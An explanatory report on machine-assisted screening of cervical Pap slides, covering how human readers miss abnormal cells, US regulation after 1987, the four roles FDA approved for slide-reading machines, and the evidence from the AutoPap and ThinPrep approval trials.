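# Machine-first screening of cervical smears and what it teaches about dividing work between AI and human reviewers

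## How Pap slides are read and what counts as a miss

Cervical screening is the routine testing of women without symptoms for cell changes that could turn into cancer of the cervix, the neck of the womb. For decades the main test has been the Pap smear. A clinician collects cells from the cervix, a laboratory stains them on a glass slide (a Pap slide), and a trained person searches the slide under a microscope. Since the 1990s machines have done part of the searching. Some choose the areas of each slide that a person then examines. One product line also has US approval to pass about 25% of slides as normal without human review, as Bengtsson and Malm explain in *Screening for Cervical Cancer Using Automated Analysis of PAP-Smears* (2014). To judge either arrangement, we need to know how people read slides and what mistakes they make.

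### Why finding precancer prevents cancer

Almost all cervical cancer starts with human papillomavirus (HPV), a common sexually transmitted infection. Most infections clear without treatment, but a minority lead to cervical intraepithelial neoplasia (CIN), an abnormal growth in the surface layer of the cervix, which pathologists grade from 1 to 3. CIN1 usually goes away and needs only watching. CIN2 and CIN3 are more likely to progress, so doctors destroy or cut out the affected tissue. In the great majority of cases, at least 10 to 12 years pass between infection and invasive cancer, according to *False Negative Results in Cervical Cancer Screening* (Macios and Nowakowski, 2022). Screening aims to find CIN2 or worse during that interval, and researchers write cases confirmed on a tissue sample as CIN2+.

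Bengtsson and Malm report that the yearly rate of cervical cancer in Sweden fell from 20 per 100,000 women in 1965 to 6.6 in 2005. In the United States, the death rate fell by 70% in the decades after Papanicolaou and Herbert Traut described the test in 1941, according to the CDC report *Regulatory Closure of Cervical Cytology Laboratories*. Other things also changed in those decades, so the test doesn't account for the whole decline, but few people in the field doubt that it accounts for most of it.

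### From the cervix to the report

For a conventional smear, the clinician scrapes the cervix with a brush or spatula and wipes the cells directly onto a slide of about 25 by 50 millimetres. The cells spread unevenly and form clumps that light cannot get through, and blood or inflammation may cover them. In liquid-based cytology, the clinician puts the cells into a vial of fluid instead, and laboratory equipment spreads them on the slide in a thin, even layer. A liquid-based slide cost at least $10 in 2014, compared with $1 or $2 for a smear. Studies conflict on whether people find more disease on liquid-based slides. The slides help machines more than people, since an experienced person can often interpret a crowded smear that image analysis cannot.

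The first reader is a cytotechnologist, called a cytoscreener in Britain, with about a year of specialised training. A conventional smear typically holds a few hundred thousand cells. The cytotechnologist examines it at low magnification, in around 1,000 views, and switches to a stronger lens when something looks wrong. In abnormal cells, the nucleus is larger and more irregular, the cell body around it is smaller, and the genetic material inside the nucleus is coarse and patchy. Reading a slide takes 5 to 10 minutes on average.

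The cytotechnologist's first reading determines what happens next. US rules, set out in the eCFR (the official online edition of federal regulations), require a supervising pathologist to confirm every slide on which the cytotechnologist reports an abnormality, or even changes from irritation and repair. Slides the cytotechnologist considers plainly normal need no such confirmation. Laboratories must recheck at least 10% of these negative slides, but most are reported after one reading, so a second person reviews the false alarms but usually not the misses.

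Reports use the Bethesda system, a standard set of categories for how the cells on the slide look. CIN grades describe biopsy tissue, which a doctor takes after examining the cervix through a magnifying instrument (colposcopy). The two scales correspond roughly as follows.

| Slide result (Bethesda) | Meaning | Matching tissue grade |
|---|---|---|
| NILM | No sign of precancer or cancer | None |
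| ASC-US | Atypical cells of uncertain significance | No fixed match |
| ASC-H | Atypical cells, high-grade change not excluded | No fixed match |
| LSIL | Low-grade change | CIN1 |
| HSIL | High-grade change | CIN2 or CIN3 |
| Squamous cell carcinoma | Cancer of the surface cells | Invasive cancer |
| Glandular categories | Atypical gland cells through to adenocarcinoma | Outside the CIN scale |

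The slide result is a prediction about the tissue, and it can understate or overstate the disease. A woman with an LSIL slide may have CIN3 or no lesion at all.

### Measuring accuracy

In an invented population of 10,000 women, 100 have CIN2+. Each woman in the population has one Pap slide, and the laboratory treats ASC-US or anything worse as abnormal.

| | CIN2+ present | CIN2+ absent | Total |
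|---|---|---|---|
| Slide reported abnormal | 70 | 495 | 565 |
| Slide reported normal | 30 | 9,405 | 9,435 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of women with disease whom the test finds, here 70 of 100, or 70%. Specificity is the share of women without disease whom the test correctly calls normal, here 9,405 of 9,900, or 95%. Both figures fall within the published ranges that Macios and Nowakowski give for Pap slides, about 30% to 87% for sensitivity and 86% to 100% for specificity. The positive predictive value, the chance that a woman with an abnormal report has the disease, is only 70 in 565, or 12%. The negative predictive value, the chance that a woman with a normal report does not have it, is 9,405 in 9,435, or 99.7%.

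The 30 women with disease and a normal report are the false negatives. They make up 30% of the women with disease and 0.3% of the normal reports. The smaller figure sounds far better but is not very informative, because disease is so rare that a laboratory could report every slide as normal without looking and still be right 99% of the time. Predictive values also depend on how common the disease is in the population. If only 50 of the 10,000 women had CIN2+ and the slides were read just as well, the positive predictive value would drop to about 7% and the negative predictive value would rise to 99.8%.

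In practice, nobody knows about the 30 missed women, because their reports are normal and they have no biopsy. Researchers therefore often run two methods on the same slides and divide the number of cases one finds by the number the other finds. If a second method caught 63 of the 100 women, its relative sensitivity would be 63/70, or 0.90. The unknown total cancels out of the division, but the comparison can't detect disease that both methods miss.

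Laboratories also use a false-negative rate that is easy to confuse with these measures. In a CDC example, a laboratory reads 1,000 slides and finds 20 abnormal. A second reading of the other 980 finds 5 more, so the laboratory missed 5 of 25 abnormal slides, a false-negative rate of 20%. CDC put the lowest achievable rate for manual reading at about 5% and thought that rates above 20% might deserve investigation. The rate counts only abnormal slides, so it leaves out women whose abnormal cells never got onto the slide.

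Repeat screening makes up for some misses. The CDC calculated that if a laboratory misses a quarter of abnormal slides, the chance of missing the same lesion three years in a row is 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.25, or about 1.6%. This assumes that the misses are independent. A lesion high in the cervical canal can be missed every time because the brush does not reach it, so the true figure must be higher.

### Three kinds of miss

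Sometimes the abnormal cells never reach the slide, because the lesion is small or out of reach or because its cells stay on the brush. This happens more often with adenocarcinoma, a cancer of gland cells that often grows inside the cervical canal. In a Swedish audit that Macios and Nowakowski cite, women with normal screening results had an 89% lower risk of squamous cancer but only a 60% lower risk of adenocarcinoma. Sampling probably explains only part of this difference, since abnormal gland cells are also harder to recognise and adenocarcinoma may develop faster.

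In other cases, abnormal cells are on the slide but the reader never sees them, because the reader skipped that spot or stopped paying attention. When a machine chooses what the reader looks at and leaves those cells out, the failure is a selection error. An interpretation error occurs when the reader looks at abnormal cells and takes them for normal ones.

If cells are missing from a slide, a machine can only warn that the slide looks too poor to read. In guided reading, the machine does most of the searching by selecting fields for a person to examine and judge. This may also change the person's judgement. *Digital Imaging in Cytopathology* (Khalbuss, Pantanowitz and Parwani, 2011) lists less fatigue and better-directed attention among the benefits. When a machine clears a slide with no human reading, it does both the searching and the judging, and no reader is there to catch its mistakes.

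It is unclear how the misses divide among these causes. The largest recent evidence comes from *Reasons for truly negative cytology reports* (Macios, Komerska and Nowakowski, 2023), a Polish study of 374 slides that laboratories had reported as normal in the 42 months before a diagnosis of cervical cancer. Three senior pathologists reread them, mixed in with 866 other screening slides. At least two of the three called 54.6% of the 374 abnormal, 24.3% normal and 12.6% unsatisfactory, and no two agreed on the rest.

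The 54.6% figure probably overstates how often the original readers missed abnormalities. The experts also called 23.9% of the comparison slides abnormal, though these had originally passed as normal and the programme's routine readers had reported only 2.6% of all smears as abnormal. Either the routine readers were overlooking abnormality on a huge scale, or the experts, who knew that the study was about missed cancers, saw it too readily. The second seems at least part of the explanation. Agreement among the three experts was also poor. Macios and Nowakowski cite several other audits in which misreading accounted for more than half of false-negative slides, others in which it accounted for between 4.6% and 15%, and one in which sampling accounted for 81%.

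None of these audits can distinguish abnormal cells the reader never saw from those the reader misjudged, because a slide doesn't show where the reader looked. Guided reading makes the distinction possible because an auditor can check whether the abnormal cells were in the selected fields.

### Why trained readers miss abnormal cells

Abnormal slides are rare. *Patterns of cervical cytological abnormalities according to the Human Development Index*, a study from Brazil, cites abnormal rates of 5.9% in England, 5.7% in Norway and 4.3% in the United States, where 0.5% of slides showed precancerous lesions. At the American rates, a cytotechnologist who reads 70 slides a day would see about three abnormal ones a day and a precancerous lesion about once every three days. Cytologists also seem to miss a larger share of abnormal cells when those cells are rare. In Boston, cytologists who judged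 photographs of cells missed 17% of the abnormal ones when half the pictures were abnormal, and 30% when only a few in a hundred were. They were experts looking at familiar material, although they didn't have to search a whole slide.

Reading slides is also monotonous. Bengtsson and Malm calculate that a person who reads 70 slides in seven hours sees about three microscope views every second, and has to stay fully alert throughout because the cells that reveal a problem may appear in only one view.

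Readers are also more likely to miss a slide with few abnormal cells. In one comparison that Macios and Nowakowski describe, 34 of 43 missed slides (79%) had fewer than 100 abnormal cells, compared with 5 of 45 slides (11%) that readers had caught. On a smear with a few hundred thousand cells, 100 is well under one in a thousand.

Readers also disagree about what they do see, so whether a slide with mild changes counts as a miss depends partly on who rereads it. When specialists reread almost 5,000 slides in a large American trial, their agreement on the milder categories was moderate, with a kappa of 0.46 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). In another American study, four laboratories serving similar populations reported between 3.8% and 9.9% of slides as abnormal.

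### The 1987 reports and the US law of 1988

On 2 November 1987 the *Wall Street Journal* published an investigation by its reporter Walt Bogdanich into laboratories that missed cancer on Pap slides. One headline read "Cut-rate Pap mills process slides using screeners with incentive to rush" (quoted in Paxton, 2010, *Cytology screening limits, by the numbers*). People at some of the laboratories read about 200 slides a day or more by hand, according to *Determining Workload with GYN Cytology Automated Screening Devices*, Birdsong's 2012 presentation to a federal advisory committee. That leaves less than two and a half minutes per slide in an eight-hour day.

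Low prices were part of the reason for the rush. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Biomed Firms Race to Improve Pap Smear Tests*, laboratories used the Pap smear as a loss leader to win doctors' other business, and some charged as little as $1. Oversight was also weak. In a resolution from early 1988, printed by the Virginia Board of Health Professions, state legislators cited the *Journal*'s investigation and noted that Virginia did not regulate the people who read Pap smears at all. Bogdanich won a Pulitzer Prize that year for the laboratory series.

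In October 1988, the U.S. Congress passed the *Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988* (CLIA), which required the health department to set a maximum number of slides that one person may screen in 24 hours and to decide when laboratories must reread slides. The department's rules, summarised in CDC's *Regulations for Implementing the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988* (1992), set the limit at 100 slides in 24 hours, spread over at least eight hours of work, and required a second reading of at least 10% of negative slides. Machine-assisted reading later got its own counting method.

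The figure of 100 had little science behind it. Birdsong told the committee that no robust data existed at the time, though "clearly a limit was needed". The limit works out to 4.8 minutes a slide, slightly less than the 5 to 10 minutes that Bengtsson and Malm give for an average reading. Under the rule, 100 is an absolute maximum that laboratories must not use as a target, and supervisors must set a limit for each reader and review it every six months. The number is still disputed. In August 2026 New York State's public health laboratory, the Wadsworth Center, proposed a statewide ceiling of 80 in *Pathology Proposed Revisions* (2026).

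### Automation before the 1990s

Bengtsson and Malm trace attempts to automate slide reading back to the Cytoanalyzer, an American machine from the 1950s that measured the size and darkness of each nucleus. It could not tell enlarged nuclei from clumps of blood cells, mucus or overlapping normal cells, so it flagged every slide, and the project ended in the early 1960s. A British machine that measured only nuclear size failed for the same reason. In Japan, Toshiba built four generations of a system called CYBEST over 15 years and ran large field trials with promising results, but never sold one. By the mid-1980s some prototypes reportedly classified slides about as well as people did, but they cost more than any laboratory would pay. Nearly all these machines had to classify whole slides by themselves, because computers could not yet store and display a cell well enough for a person to judge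 it. Once computers could do this, in the late 1980s, designers could let a machine find the suspicious cells and leave the decision to a cytotechnologist.

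## Choosing what the machine decides

A laboratory that adopts a slide-reading machine must decide how much to leave to it. Since 1995, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has approved machines for four roles. The table lists them from least to most machine authority.

| Role | Systems and year of US approval | What the machine decides | Does a person look at every slide? |
|---|---|---|---|
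| Second check | PAPNET (1995), AutoPap 300 QC (1995) | What deserves another look after a person has called the slide normal | Yes, all of it |
| Guided reading | ThinPrep Imaging System (2003), FocalPoint Guided Screener (2008) | Which 22 or 10 fields of view the person reads | Yes, the chosen fields, then all of it if anything looks abnormal |
| Gallery | Genius (2024) | Which 30 cell images the person reads | Yes, the gallery, with a scan of the whole slide beside it |
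| Clearing | AutoPap Primary Screening System (1998), later FocalPoint | Which slides, up to 25%, need no reader | No |

Of these systems, only the AutoPap primary screening system and its successor, the FocalPoint Slide Profiler, could pass a slide without a person viewing it. The labels are a poor guide to this difference. Cytyc's *Imaging System*, the labelling for the ThinPrep machine, also uses the word "primary", but that machine may not pass a slide until a person has read the selected fields.

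A hypothetical slide can show what each role changes. It has 40 high-grade abnormal cells in one corner and many thousands of normal ones, and it is prepared as the machine requires. Readers often miss the abnormal cells when a slide has so few.

### How the machines score cells

All these machines photograph the slide through a microscope, pick out cells or clumps of cells, and score and rank them. They differ in where the scores come from.

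In the older designs, engineers chose what to measure. The ThinPrep imager scores cells on their visible features and on how dark the nucleus is. Darkness matters because abnormal nuclei often contain extra DNA, and the company's own stain makes a nucleus darker the more DNA it holds. A laboratory therefore can't use a different stain. FocalPoint scans each slide at several magnifications and scores its fields separately for single cells, cell groups and thick groups. It then combines the field scores into one number from 0 to 1 for the slide, according to *The impact of digital imaging in the field of cytopathology* (Pantanowitz, Hornish and Goulart, 2009).

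A neural network learns its scoring rule from many cells that experts have labelled. A training program adjusts the network's internal numbers until its output matches the labels. PAPNET already used neural networks in the 1990s. Genius uses a convolutional network, which passes small filters across an image to pick up edges and textures and combines these, layer by layer, into larger patterns. Developers don't have to specify the measurements of an abnormal nucleus in advance, but it's harder to say afterwards why the network passed over a particular cell. According to FDA's *Evaluation of Automatic Class III Designation for Genius Digital Diagnostics System*, a typical scan has more than 6 billion pixels and shows between 5,000 and 100,000 cells. The authorised version of the network is locked, so it doesn't keep learning from a laboratory's slides.

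How a laboratory uses the scores matters as much as how the machine computes them. To choose 22 fields, a machine only has to rank the fields within each slide, and it chooses 22 even when the slide is normal. Clearing a slide requires comparing its score with a fixed threshold, so a given score must mean the same thing on every slide. If a weak batch of stain made every nucleus paler, the ranking within each slide might hardly change, but some abnormal slides could fall below the threshold and be cleared.

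### A second check on normal slides

Suppose a cytotechnologist reads the whole imagined slide, misses the 40 cells and calls it normal. A laboratory with PAPNET would then have sent the slide to a central scanning site, where the neural network picked out suspicious cells. The site returned pictures of them on tape or CD-ROM, which someone in the laboratory viewed on a monitor. AutoPap 300 QC scored slides so that people could reread the more suspicious ones instead of a random sample.

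If the machine also misses the 40 cells, probably nobody will catch the error. But the woman is hardly worse off than she would have been without the machine, because a person had already read her whole slide, assuming that first readers don't get careless when they know a check will follow. If the machine does find the cells, the first reader's error is caught only if the second person recognises what is in the pictures. CDC's *Appendix B. Automated Rescreening of Pap Smear Slides* warned that a laboratory with such a machine was not necessarily less likely to have a serious problem, since its staff still interpreted the cells.

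The approvals kept both machines in this modest role. FDA's *Neuromedical Systems, Inc.; Premarket Approval of the PAPNET Testing System* (1996) limited PAPNET to smears that a laboratory had reported as negative, and did not let it replace the rechecks that the rules already required. FDA's *Neopath, Inc.; Premarket Approval of the AutoPap 300 QC System* (1996) limited AutoPap 300 QC to conventional smears that a screener had called normal and satisfactory, and required laboratories to keep their separate second reading of high-risk slides.

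A second check is expensive for each abnormal slide it finds. In the CDC example given earlier, rereading 980 negative slides turned up 5 that the laboratory had missed. At a hypothetical $10 a slide, each abnormal slide found would cost $1,960. The check also saves no reading time, because the laboratory's staff have already read every slide. Pantanowitz and colleagues give the cost per abnormal case as a main reason PAPNET left the US market, along with the awkwardness of sending slides away and getting pictures back.

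PAPNET's maker, Neuromedical Systems, had the most successful stock market launch of any diagnostics company in 1995 and reached a valuation of $400 million. It filed for bankruptcy in March 1999. In Vivo's *Demise of a Wall Street Star* reported that a competitor, AutoCyte, was bidding for the company's intellectual property and planned to share it with NeoPath, the maker of AutoPap, for about $12 million in all. PAPNET's approval eventually passed to the medical technology company Becton Dickinson (BD), and the FDA lists it as withdrawn on 4 June 2009.

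### Guided reading at the microscope

In guided reading, the machine works first. The ThinPrep imager stores the positions of 22 fields, and a motorised microscope takes the cytotechnologist to each in turn. If all 22 look normal, the cytotechnologist can finish the case there. If one looks abnormal, the cytotechnologist marks it with a keypad, and the microscope then guides them through the entire area of cells. The FocalPoint Guided Screener works in much the same way with 10 fields, plus one at the start to check that the microscope is correctly positioned, as Khalbuss and colleagues describe.

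The machine needs to include only one of the 40 cells on the imagined slide in the fields it selects. If the reader recognises that cell, they have to go through the whole slide. If the fields contain none of the 40, the reader sees only normal cells and calls the slide normal. This is a selection error, and the reader has no reason to suspect it. The laboratory discovers the miss only if the slide is one of the few it rechecks among those called normal.

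FocalPoint ranks whole slides as well as fields, and it selects the highest-ranked 15% of the slides that readers called normal for a second reading. This should be better than a random recheck at catching interpretation errors, where the machine scored the slide as suspicious but the reader called it normal. It probably helps less with selection errors, because a machine that missed the 40 cells when it chose the fields probably also gave the slide a low score.

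Guided reading cuts the area a person examines on a normal slide by about 70%, according to Pantanowitz and colleagues, so the person "reads" the slide without seeing most of it. The reader also has to check for signs of infection in the fields the machine selects, and can use those fields to judge whether the sample contains enough cells. Some of this information seems to get lost. In Cytyc's approval trial, readers recorded benign changes such as infections on 4.2% of slides when they searched the whole slide, and on 3.1% of the same slides when the machine guided them.

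The ThinPrep imager accepts only ThinPrep slides, a liquid-based type from the same company, and its labelling excludes broken slides and those with badly fitted coverslips. In the trial it could not read 7.1% of 10,359 slides, most often because of air bubbles. When the machine detects such a failure, the slide goes back to the ordinary procedure and a person reads it in full.

FocalPoint's guided version took longer to reach the market. Citing people familiar with the matter, Titus reported in *How Pap test automation is playing out* (2006) that TriPath, the product's maker at the time, had withdrawn an application in 2005 and was repeating the clinical trial. The FDA approved the guided version in late 2008, by which time BD owned the product. CancerNetwork's *FDA Approves New Imaging System to Enhance Cervical Cancer Detection* (2008) describes it as a system for laboratories that use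 SurePath, BD's brand of liquid-based slide.

### A gallery beside the whole slide

Genius, made by Hologic, replaces the microscope with a screen. A scanner makes a digital image of the whole slide, and the network selects cells and cell clusters and shows them as small pictures in five rows of six. The reader can ask for six more in each row. The first four rows group the pictures by diagnostic category, giving priority to abnormal cells and then to cells that help the reader judge whether the sample is adequate. The last row shows any infectious organisms. The software also counts the squamous cells (flat surface cells) on the slide.

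The scan is beside the gallery, so the reader can jump from a picture to its place on the slide, or move around and zoom in anywhere. It is debatable whether this arrangement gives the machine more authority than guided reading at a microscope does. A cropped picture shows less of a cell's surroundings than a microscope field, but the reader can always view the rest of the slide.

On the imagined slide, a reader could catch the machine's error by finding the 40 cells elsewhere in the scan, but would need a reason to look there. Under the instructions, users must review the entire gallery before giving a result and should examine the glass slide under a microscope if they are uncertain about the diagnosis. A reader who is wrong but confident therefore has no reason to examine the glass. If the 40 cells are in the gallery and the reader misjudges them, the software does not change the reader's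 result. A colleague who rechecks the case can still open the stored images and see what the first reader saw.

The gallery contains the most suspicious material the network could find, even on a normal slide, so readers can't treat a doubtful-looking picture as proof of disease. In a small study that the FDA describes, three cytotechnologists repeatedly examined galleries from five normal slides. In 16% of these examinations they marked at least one picture as abnormal.

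The FDA has authorised Genius for ThinPrep slides only. It says cytologists and pathologists should interpret the images together with the woman's screening history and other risk factors, which the network does not receive.

### Clearing slides that nobody reads

On 5 May 1998 FDA approved AutoPap for the first reading of slides. According to the approval statement, reproduced in *Reader, Cervical Cytology Slide, Automated*, the system identifies up to 25% of successfully processed slides as needing no further review and selects at least 15% for a second manual review. The approval originally covered only conventional smears, and FDA extended it to SurePath slides in 2001.

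If the machine successfully processes 1,000 slides, the laboratory may report up to 250 of them (25%) as normal without anyone looking at them. Cytotechnologists read the rest, and at least 150 slides get a second reading. A slide must also score below the fixed threshold to be cleared, so a batch with many suspicious slides would have fewer cleared.

The second readings go to the highest-ranking slides among those a person has called normal, so a slide the machine has cleared never gets one. If the imagined slide scores above the threshold and the cytotechnologist misses the 40 cells, a colleague has a fair chance of finding them. If it scores below the threshold, it goes straight into the archive. Nobody in the routine process can then catch the error, and the woman has to rely on her next screening test.

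Laboratories had good reasons to let the machine clear slides without human review. Gene Pawlick, who ran a large Kaiser laboratory in California, told Titus that this was "a godsend" when cytotechnologists were scarce. David Wilbur of Massachusetts General Hospital argued that it also reduced false alarms, since reviewers can't wrongly call a slide abnormal if they never see it. But they also can't find any disease on it, so the argument works only if the cleared slides contain almost no disease.

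Wilbur also thought that readers stay more alert when a larger share of the slides left for them is abnormal. The effect is probably small, because the share changes little. If 50 of 1,000 slides are abnormal and the machine clears 250 normal ones, the abnormal share rises from 5% to 6.7%. In the Boston experiment described earlier, cytologists missed fewer abnormal cells when these were common, but the experiment compared a share of a few percent with one of 50%.

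#### The dispute over high-risk slides

The 1998 approval excludes slides that the laboratory designates as "high risk", usually because of the woman's history, such as an earlier abnormal result. Several users whom Titus interviewed, mostly unwilling to be named, thought this was backwards because, if the machine improves screening, the women in most danger should benefit. They also pointed out that the labelling for SurePath slides mentioned high-risk slides in the clinical study, and some took this as permission to include them. One laboratory ran its high-risk slides through FocalPoint for the ranking and then had people read all of them.

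The FDA was reportedly concerned that many high-risk slides in a batch would push other abnormal slides down the ranking. The users replied that the threshold for clearing is fixed, so a slide that scores above it can't drop below it because of other slides in the batch. This answers part of the concern well.

A simpler reason to exclude high-risk slides is that the same error rate produces more missed cases among them. If the machine wrongly clears 2% of abnormal slides, it misses one case among 1,000 ordinary slides with 50 abnormal ones, and four among 1,000 high-risk slides with 200 abnormal ones. The users' objection is strong when the machine only ranks slides that a person will read anyway, as in the laboratory that read them all, but much weaker when the machine clears slides without human review.

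#### How much laboratories cleared

In 2006, Pawlick's and Wilbur's laboratories were each clearing about 20% of their slides. An unnamed laboratory would normally have cleared 23% to 24%, but removing high-risk slides lowered this to about 18%. It often learned of a woman's risk status only after her slide was in the machine, so staff had to pull slides out. Titus also reports that many European laboratories cleared as many as 50%, twice the US ceiling, but does not name or count them.

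Not every laboratory had this choice. Neither FocalPoint nor the ThinPrep imager accepts the other's liquid-based slides, and Titus found laboratories wary of converting samples from one type to the other, which the FDA had not approved. A laboratory that chose ThinPrep vials had therefore largely committed itself to having a person look at every slide, whether or not it realized this.

### Systems in use in 2026

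FocalPoint still appears to be on sale. In April 2026 BD listed the guided version on its US website, along with the option not to review up to 25% of the lowest-risk slides. FDA's *Premarket Approval (PMA)* record for the AutoPap line showed no withdrawal in May 2026. These records don't show how many laboratories still let the machine clear slides, and there are signs that the product is near the end of its life. FDA's *TPLC* page for automated Pap slide readers shows no new approvals of any kind since 2022. By June 2026 it also showed 16 reports of device problems for 2026, compared with seven in the previous five years combined. Of the 23 reports, 20 concerned false negatives. The page does not identify the machines, and a report alone doesn't establish that a machine was at fault.

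With the company's newer product, a person again reviews every slide. BD (2024) announced a partnership in January 2024 with the software firm Techcyte, whose algorithm selects cells from a scanned slide for a person to evaluate. BD's diagnostics business has since become Waters Advanced Diagnostics, which distributes the software as SureView. Techcyte (2026) reports that Cytolab, a laboratory in Karlsruhe, Germany, used to combine manual screening with FocalPoint and has used SureView for its routine screening since January 2026. Cytologists there assess each case and sign it out. SureView can be sold for clinical use in Europe, but in the United States it is for research only.

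Public screening programmes are also starting to use galleries. In November 2026 the hospital in Rovereto, in the Italian province of Trentino, introduced a system that scans Pap slides and shows staff a gallery of 30 images. The hospital's pathologists still make the final decision. The province analyses about 40,000 cervical samples a year, including both HPV tests and Pap slides, and is short of cytotechnologists. Dazebaonews' *Tumore del collo dell'utero* (2026) does not name the product, though the number of images matches Genius.

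## Testing a device before approval

Before a company can sell a slide-reading machine in the United States, it must show FDA that laboratories using the machine find disease at least about as well as laboratories that don't. Small differences matter because so many women take the test. In the early 1990s, American laboratories read more than 50 million Pap slides a year and reported about 2 million as abnormal, according to FDA's *Points to Consider for Cervical Cytology Devices* (1994), the agency's advice to companies planning a trial. If a machine caused laboratories to miss one more abnormal slide in a hundred, about 20,000 more women a year would wrongly get a normal report.

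### What FDA wanted from a trial

The FDA's advice was not binding, but it covered the main choices in designing a trial. The agency warned that poor planning was the most common reason applications failed, and that a badly planned study was almost impossible to repair afterwards.

The FDA preferred trials in which laboratories entered every eligible woman's slide during a set period, so that a company could not pick slides that suited its machine. For machines that read conventional smears, a company could use slides from an archive, but the FDA would treat the results only as evidence of feasibility. The agency wanted three to five sites, some with low rates of disease and some with high rates, and at most one could be the manufacturer's own. Each site needed enough normal and abnormal slides for its results to be assessed on their own.

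Tests usually compared the device with a person reading the whole slide at a microscope. Readers were not allowed to know the other method's result or their colleagues' decisions. The company had to test the finished product rather than a prototype.

Deciding what counts as the truth is harder. FDA ranked the possible reference diagnoses. The best is the woman's health over the following years, but that takes a long time to learn. Next is a biopsy, although the doctor may miss the lesion when taking it, and it isn't practical to biopsy large numbers of women with normal slides. Third is colposcopy with samples from suspicious areas. FDA also accepted a lower-ranked substitute, a panel of experts who reread the slide. The trials of the ThinPrep Imaging System and Genius both used panels.

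A trial also needs a definition of success. FDA's example tests the assumption that both methods sort slides identically into negative, ASC-US, and LSIL or worse. This test can show that a machine is better or worse than manual reading, but not that the two are equally good, because a small trial can miss a real difference. Statisticians usually solve this by fixing a non-inferiority margin, the largest loss they would accept, before the trial. If the margin is 5 percentage points, the whole 95% confidence interval (the range of differences reasonably compatible with the data) must lie above −5. FDA's 1994 advice set no such margin, and its summaries of the ThinPrep and Genius trials don't state one either.

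### AutoPap's rejection and approval

In June 1996, the FDA received NeoPath's application to let AutoPap clear slides. An expert panel reviewed it that September and recommended against approval. According to The Gray Sheet's *In Brief*, the panel called for more prospective studies comparing AutoPap with ordinary reading by cytologists. The existing evidence probably hadn't settled that comparison. The FDA had already approved AutoPap for rechecking slides that people had called normal, but a machine can be good at finding slides that people missed and still be unsafe as the only check on a slide.

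NeoPath added prospective data in August 1997. *The AutoPap System for primary screening in cervical cytology* (Wilbur, Prey and colleagues, 1998) describes a trial that put the same slides through two complete laboratory procedures. In the ordinary procedure, cytotechnologists read every slide, and the laboratory then reread a random 10% for quality control. In the AutoPap procedure, the laboratory archived about the lowest-ranked 25% as normal. Cytotechnologists read the rest and could see each slide's ranking score, and roughly the highest-ranked 15% got a second reading. When the two procedures gave different results for a slide, the investigators established a reference diagnosis for it.

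The AutoPap procedure found more of the slides with ASC-US or worse and more of those with LSIL or worse. It also improved specificity and did equally well at recognising unsatisfactory slides. Wilbur and colleagues reported that the results were statistically significant.

This comparison does not isolate the effect of clearing slides. Take an invented example with 100 abnormal slides. In the ordinary procedure, readers find 80 and the random recheck finds 2 of the 20 they missed, for a total of 82. In the AutoPap procedure, the machine wrongly clears 4, which go into the archive unread. Readers find 77 of the remaining 96, and the targeted recheck finds 10 of the 19 they missed, for a total of 87. A better recheck could therefore outweigh the harm from clearing. The total is what matters to a laboratory that adopts the whole procedure, but it is not evidence for copying only the clearing.

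Reviewers re-examined only the slides on which the two results disagreed, so if AutoPap cleared an abnormal slide that the cytotechnologist had also called normal, nobody looked at it again. This method is a fair test of which procedure catches more, but it can't show how much disease both missed.

Reports differ on the size of the trial. Medtech Insight's *In Brief* says that NeoPath submitted data from about 31,500 slides, while Oncology NEWS International's *FDA Approves NeoPath's AutoPap For Primary Pap Smear Screening* gives more than 25,000 slides from five laboratories. The larger number most likely counts all the slides submitted, and the smaller one those left after exclusions. If so, up to a fifth of the slides would have been excluded, which is high but not implausible, since the later ThinPrep trial lost 11%.

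On 28 January 1998 the panel voted 8–0 for approval "with conditions", according to The Gray Sheet's *NeoPath AutoPap Automated Pap Smear Analyzer Recommended for Primary Screening*. FDA approved the system on 5 May, with the restrictions described earlier. The panel may have asked for some of these, but NeoPath itself proposed the 25% limit on clearing slides. Its chief executive, Alan Nelson, told The Dark Report (1998), a newsletter for laboratory managers, that the company had asked for less than it thought AutoPap could handle. He said that at 25% the company could show that the system was better than ordinary practice, and that it hoped to win higher rates as the software improved.

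### The ThinPrep Imaging System trial

The trial of guided reading came closer to FDA's preferred design. According to the agency's summary, reproduced in Innolitics' *ThinPrep (R) Imaging System*, four American laboratories entered 10,742 specimens from women who came for routine screening or after an earlier abnormal result. The same cytotechnologist read each slide twice, first by hand and then, at least 48 days later and in a different order, with the machine. If a slide needed a pathologist, the same pathologist saw it both times. This removed differences between readers from the comparison.

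The analysis excluded 383 specimens because of study errors, another 732 because the machine could not read them, and 77 because they were unsatisfactory on at least one reading. That left 9,550. Hologic, which now owns the product, reports the results in its *Operation Summary and Clinical Information*.

| Threshold | Sensitivity by hand | Sensitivity with machine | Difference in points (95% interval) | Specificity by hand | Specificity with machine |
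|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASC-US or worse | 75.6% | 82.0% | +6.4 (2.6 to 10.0) | 97.6% | 97.8% |
| LSIL or worse | 79.7% | 79.2% | −0.5 (−5.0 to 4.0) | 99.0% | 99.1% |
| HSIL or worse | 74.1% | 79.9% | +5.8 (−1.1 to 12.6) | 99.4% | 99.6% |

In the HSIL row, a high-grade slide counts as found only if the reader called it HSIL or cancer. One called LSIL counts as missed, although the woman would still have had an abnormal report.

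The only clear gain in sensitivity was at the lowest threshold, and it came mostly from the mildest slides. Among the slides the reference panel examined, readers called 112 abnormal ones normal by hand and 68 with the machine. ASC-US slides accounted for 38 of that reduction of 44. The number of HSIL slides called normal fell from 6 of 138 to 2, which is encouraging, but the numbers are too small to prove much. At the LSIL threshold, the machine would have failed a non-inferiority test with a 3-point margin, because the interval extends to −5.0. The FDA nevertheless concluded that the system was as safe and effective as manual reading.

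Readers using the machine were worse at recognising unsatisfactory slides. They identified 8 of the 58 slides that an independent pathologist judged unsatisfactory, compared with 17 identified by manual screening. In response, Cytyc recommended that laboratories count cells under newer Bethesda criteria.

#### What a small check of agreed normals revealed

The reference panel of three independent pathologists examined all 639 slides on which the two readings disagreed, all 355 that both called abnormal, and a random 428 of the 8,550 that both called normal. The panel found three ASC-US slides among the 428. Each of the 428 represented about 20 slides, which implies that both methods missed about 60 ASC-US slides.

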